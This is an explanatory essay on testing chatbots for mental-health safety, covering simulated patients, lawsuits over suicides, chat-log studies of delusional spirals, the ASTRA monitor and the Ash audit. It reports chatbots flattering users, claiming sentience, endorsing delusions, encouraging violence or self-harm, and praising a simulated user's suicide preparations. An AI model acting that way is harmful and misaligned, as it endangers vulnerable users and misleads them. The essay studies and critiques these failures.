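Despite these problems, there are good reasons to test chatbots on simulated patients first. Otherwise, finding out how a chatbot responds to people on the edge of suicide means letting it talk to them. Huang and colleagues point out that testing on real patients makes it difficult to manage risk and obtain consent, and repeatedly exposes patients to poor models. Asking healthy people to pretend to be suicidal is slow and expensive, and raises ethical questions of its own. The VERA-MH developers estimated in May 2026 that a full automated evaluation of one chatbot costs about $220, which a company could afford before every release.

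Simulation is most convincing when used to find failures. If a chatbot tells a simulated mother that an urgent symptom can wait until morning, its developer needs to fix that fault, even if no real mother would have phrased the question that way. This search requires only messages that someone might plausibly send and a person to check that the reply is as bad as the automated judge reported.

Comparing chatbots is harder, but still possible when the differences are large. If every chatbot faces the same overly talkative patients, some of the distortion affects them all equally. Huang and colleagues' trained model beat the untrained one with two other kinds of simulated patient and with two other judges, so that result didn't depend on a single simulator. When Hoang and colleagues changed the model that played the counselor, no simulated patient moved more than two places in their ranking.

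Small differences between chatbots are less trustworthy, because some errors affect one chatbot more than another. The VERA-MH judge agreed with clinicians much more closely on GPT-4o than on Gemini 3. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5, and most about the severity of harm when rating Claude 4 Sonnet. A gap of two or three percentage points between such chatbots could easily come from the judge's errors.

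None of this shows that a chatbot's score predicts what happens to its users. Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results apply to real conversations or to real people's outcomes. To find out, researchers would have to score several chatbots in simulation, measure how often each fails with real users, and check whether the chatbots rank in the same order on both measures.

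## What do real conversations show that simulations cannot?

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the full log of nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Rottenberg also had a human therapist who, according to her mother, did not know she was suicidal.

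Evaluators who scored only the transcript would credit ChatGPT with the referral. They would not see that Rottenberg was withholding what she told ChatGPT from the one professional who could have acted on it.

### What transcripts and lawsuits establish

A chat log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is plausible because someone who has confided in a chatbot may feel less need to tell anyone else. But Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts from everyone even if she had never used one.

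Her parents chose not to sue, but many other families have. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's suit over the death of his 15-year-old son as one of 33 coordinated cases against the company. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers the case of a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) reports on another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

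Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

A complaint is one side's account. It may quote real messages, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which ones. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Until a court rules, the claim that ChatGPT caused a death remains an allegation, even when nobody disputes the death or the messages.

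A collection of cases also cannot show how often harm occurs. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR calculates that this is about 1.35 million people, based on 900 million users. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if every reply they received were ideal, and some of them would leave long chat logs behind. Lawsuits also leave out the people whom a chatbot helped through a bad night. A documented conversation can still prove that a chatbot is capable of a particular reply.

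### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

In the most detailed study so far, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o and some with GPT-5, both since superseded.

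Five members of the team read samples from all the logs and started a list of behaviors, which the team narrowed from 53 to 28. Examples include a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then labeled every message, using the three messages before it as context.

The researchers compared a sample of 560 of the model's labels with their own judgments. The model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.57), but agreement varied greatly between behaviors. Kappa was only 0.08 for whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities. For the two most sensitive behaviors, two researchers checked every message the model had labeled. They confirmed 69 of its 81 labels for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of its 133 for violent thoughts.

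In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. They responded inconsistently to danger.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
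| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper gives a second figure, 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged violence. This is probably a mistake, because it almost exactly matches how often they discouraged it.

Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

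The logs also show patterns that most simulations leave out. The median conversation had 14 messages, within the range of the ten- or twenty-turn tests. But the users averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages each, so much of what happened to them spanned many sessions. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A test that starts each conversation fresh can't reproduce that. Another participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

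The sample selection limits what these figures can show. Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why every remaining log contains delusional thinking. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter everyone else.

### Who drives the delusion?

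Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people, gathered in the same project, to study how delusional messages affect later ones. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and the effect fades exponentially. After *t* further messages from the party being influenced, the remaining effect is:

*β* × *e*^(−*λt*)

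Here *β* is the initial strength and *λ* is the rate of decay. The effect is measured in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column of the table shows the formula's result at *t* = 5.

| Influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life, in messages | Left after five messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
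| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.32 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly disappears within a few replies. The chatbot's own earlier messages affect its later replies less at first, but for much longer. Because the chatbots often endorsed delusions, these effects accumulated, and the chatbot's influence on itself was on average the largest of the four influences. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

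A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user explained the data much less well, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo their users.

These conversations don't prove that the chatbots made anyone more delusional. A developing manic episode, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional over several days, and the chatbot's replies would precede many of those messages without causing them. The model that labeled each message also saw the three before it, so a delusional message may have made the next one look more delusional than it was. An experiment could settle the question, but researchers would have to encourage delusions in real people, which would be unethical.

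Mehta and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. They also conclude that evaluators should base their tests on real conversations, either by replaying them or by training simulated users on them.

### Turning reported cases into tests

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, describes a test built from news reports instead of chat logs. It uses 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. In one, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment set out to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman, and died after a fall on the way.

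They turned the cases into simulated conversations in four steps:

1. GPT-5 summarized what the chatbot did in each case and what happened to the user.
2. GPT-5 wrote new scenarios with the same pattern of harm, five for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income. This produced 2,160 scenarios (18 × 24 × 5).
3. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation, beginning with everyday messages and then moving through the clinical stages of the condition, with three to five messages per stage.
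4. Four chatbots, all since superseded, replied to these messages in order. GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply improved the user's situation, worsened it or made no difference.

Across all the chatbots, 53% of the rated replies improved the situation and 37% worsened it. The table shows the share that improved it.

| Chatbot | Average across conditions | First stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
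| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 76.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Sao10K Euryale, a role-playing model | 25.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |

Three of the four chatbots did clearly better in the fourth stage, when the danger was more explicit, than in the first. As with Owen's guitar, one simulated user's preparations for death looked like ordinary tidying up. The user described setting up automatic bill payments, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece, and Gemma called this practical and brave.

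The figures in the table are better evidence that chatbots miss early signs than the result Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress, that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages. Those stages make up half of the stages tested (12 of 24 across the six conditions), so about 50% of the harmful replies would fall there by chance.

The researchers also report that three chatbots deteriorated severely in the fifth stage. But only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and homicide was among the hardest conditions throughout. Gemma did better in the fifth stage than in the homicide scenarios overall, improving the situation in 51.1% of its replies compared with 37.8%.

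Building scenarios from real cases ensures that a test covers harms people have reported, but the conversations are still simulated. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user got worse however well the chatbot replied. The judge received a description of the scenario, including the expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. It could miss a harmful pattern like Daniel's repeated requests for reassurance, and the description of the bad ending may have made its judgments harsher. GPT-5 also wrote the messages that it was later tested on, and a smaller model from the same family judged the replies.

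The 2,160 scenarios contain no more evidence about real harm than the original 18 cases do. Some of those cases are based on lawsuits, so an unproven allegation can become the template for 120 scenarios.

### Monitoring whole conversations

A company can check a chatbot's conversations after they happen instead of predicting how it will behave. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that uses GPT-5-Chat (since superseded) to read a whole conversation and look for eight kinds of risk behavior. The user's four are thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the therapy chatbot for something else. The chatbot's four are a poor response to thoughts of self-harm, a poor response to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

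To test ASTRA, three clinicians wrote 100 conversations, about half with 15 to 30 turns and the rest with up to 60. They made about half of the risk behaviors subtle. Two other people labeled each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Behavior | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
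| Chatbot responds poorly to self-harm | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot responds poorly to thoughts of harming others | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot is rude or inappropriate | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and *specificity* is the share of safe conversations that it does not flag. ASTRA found every user with thoughts of self-harm, including the subtle cases, but it missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded poorly to such thoughts. Accuracy barely reflects these misses because most conversations contained no such failure.

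The human raters worked from the same written instructions as ASTRA, which probably helped them agree with it. Szoke cautions that the results, which come entirely from invented conversations, don't show that ASTRA is ready for use with real people.

### Why an accurate monitor raises so many false alarms

The test conversations also involved danger far more often than real ones do. Suppose a company screens 100,000 users in a week with a monitor that has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the rate is 0.15%, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, 150 of those users are planning or intending suicide.

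| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 149 | 999 | 1,148 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,851 | 98,852 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 149 of the 1,148 flags, or 13%, are correct. The monitor wrongly flags just 1% of safe users, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the flags. If a fifth of the conversations contained the danger, roughly as in ASTRA's test set, about 96% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

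A specificity of 99.9% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but a small validation study can't show that a monitor is that good. ASTRA raised no false alarms about self-harm in roughly 79 conversations that contained none. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.8%, which would mean almost 3,800 false alarms among these 100,000 users.

Real data show the same effect. *Beyond Simulations* is an audit of the therapy app Ash by its developer, Slingshot AI, and two academic researchers. Clinicians found thoughts of suicide or self-harm in six of the audit's 600 randomly chosen conversations. The LLM judge flagged all six and did not flag 99.2% of the others, but five of its 11 flags were false alarms.

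The full audit covered 20,000 conversations, with four runs of the judge on each. At first, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the app's safety classifier had missed. They confirmed a risk in only 45 of these 276 conversations. There were soon more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the researchers raised the threshold to flags in three of the four runs.

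Across the audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a risk. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. In one of the other three, the user had received resources seven days earlier and received them again three days later, so judging Ash on that session alone could be misleading.

The audit also found language that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One user had created a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and for how close they felt to it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier detected no risk, but the chatbot recognized the code from earlier and offered help. However, the users in the audit had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from those who had not.

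Moore and colleagues suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. In the example with 100,000 users, the responders would have to review almost eight conversations for each person in danger.

### What trials with patients can detect

Only studies of real people can show whether a chatbot helps or harms them, and a randomized trial is the best way to separate its effect from other influences. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot for adults in the United States with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms improved significantly more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list.

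That is direct evidence of benefit, which no simulation can provide. But a comparison with a waiting list shows only that the chatbot was better than waiting, not that it was as good as a therapist or a self-help book. A result for one therapy chatbot under trial conditions also doesn't carry over to a general-purpose assistant that someone uses alone at night.

Trials of this kind usually report the average change in symptoms, which can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 90 people improve by 5 points on a depression scale and 10 get worse by 10 points. The average score still improves by 3.5 points. To find the harm, the researchers would have to report how many people got worse and compare that number with the control group's.

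Rare harm is even harder to detect. If a chatbot caused a suicide attempt in one user out of 1,000, a trial in which 100 people used it would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such attempt (1 − 0.999^100). With 3,000 users, the chance would be 95%. Even then, a single attempt wouldn't show that the chatbot was the cause, since some attempts would probably occur in the control group too.

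A trial's length matters as much as its size. Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months, and the users in Moore and colleagues' study had hundreds of conversations. A trial that lasts a few weeks could end before that kind of dependence forms. Researchers can follow people for longer after a product's release, but they lose the random assignment that made the trial convincing.

### What the law requires

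Regulators have started to impose duties on chatbot companies, mostly in response to reported deaths. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, the first US law to establish safeguards for AI chatbots. As passed, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year how many referrals they made.

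Illinois took a different approach the same year with Public Act 104-0054, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for supporting tasks.

Neither law, as passed, requires a multi-turn test. California's annual count of crisis referrals is also a poor measure of quality. The count rises by one whether a chatbot gives Owen a crisis number as soon as he mentions his dog, waits until the following week, or drops the subject when he objects.

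The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. As NPR notes, general-purpose chatbots are neither marketed nor regulated as health technology. Companies can therefore release them without giving the FDA the evidence it would expect for a device that treats depression.

State attorneys general are also applying pressure. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter created no new legal duties, but the suits that eight attorneys general filed in October 2026 could lead to court orders or settlements that do.
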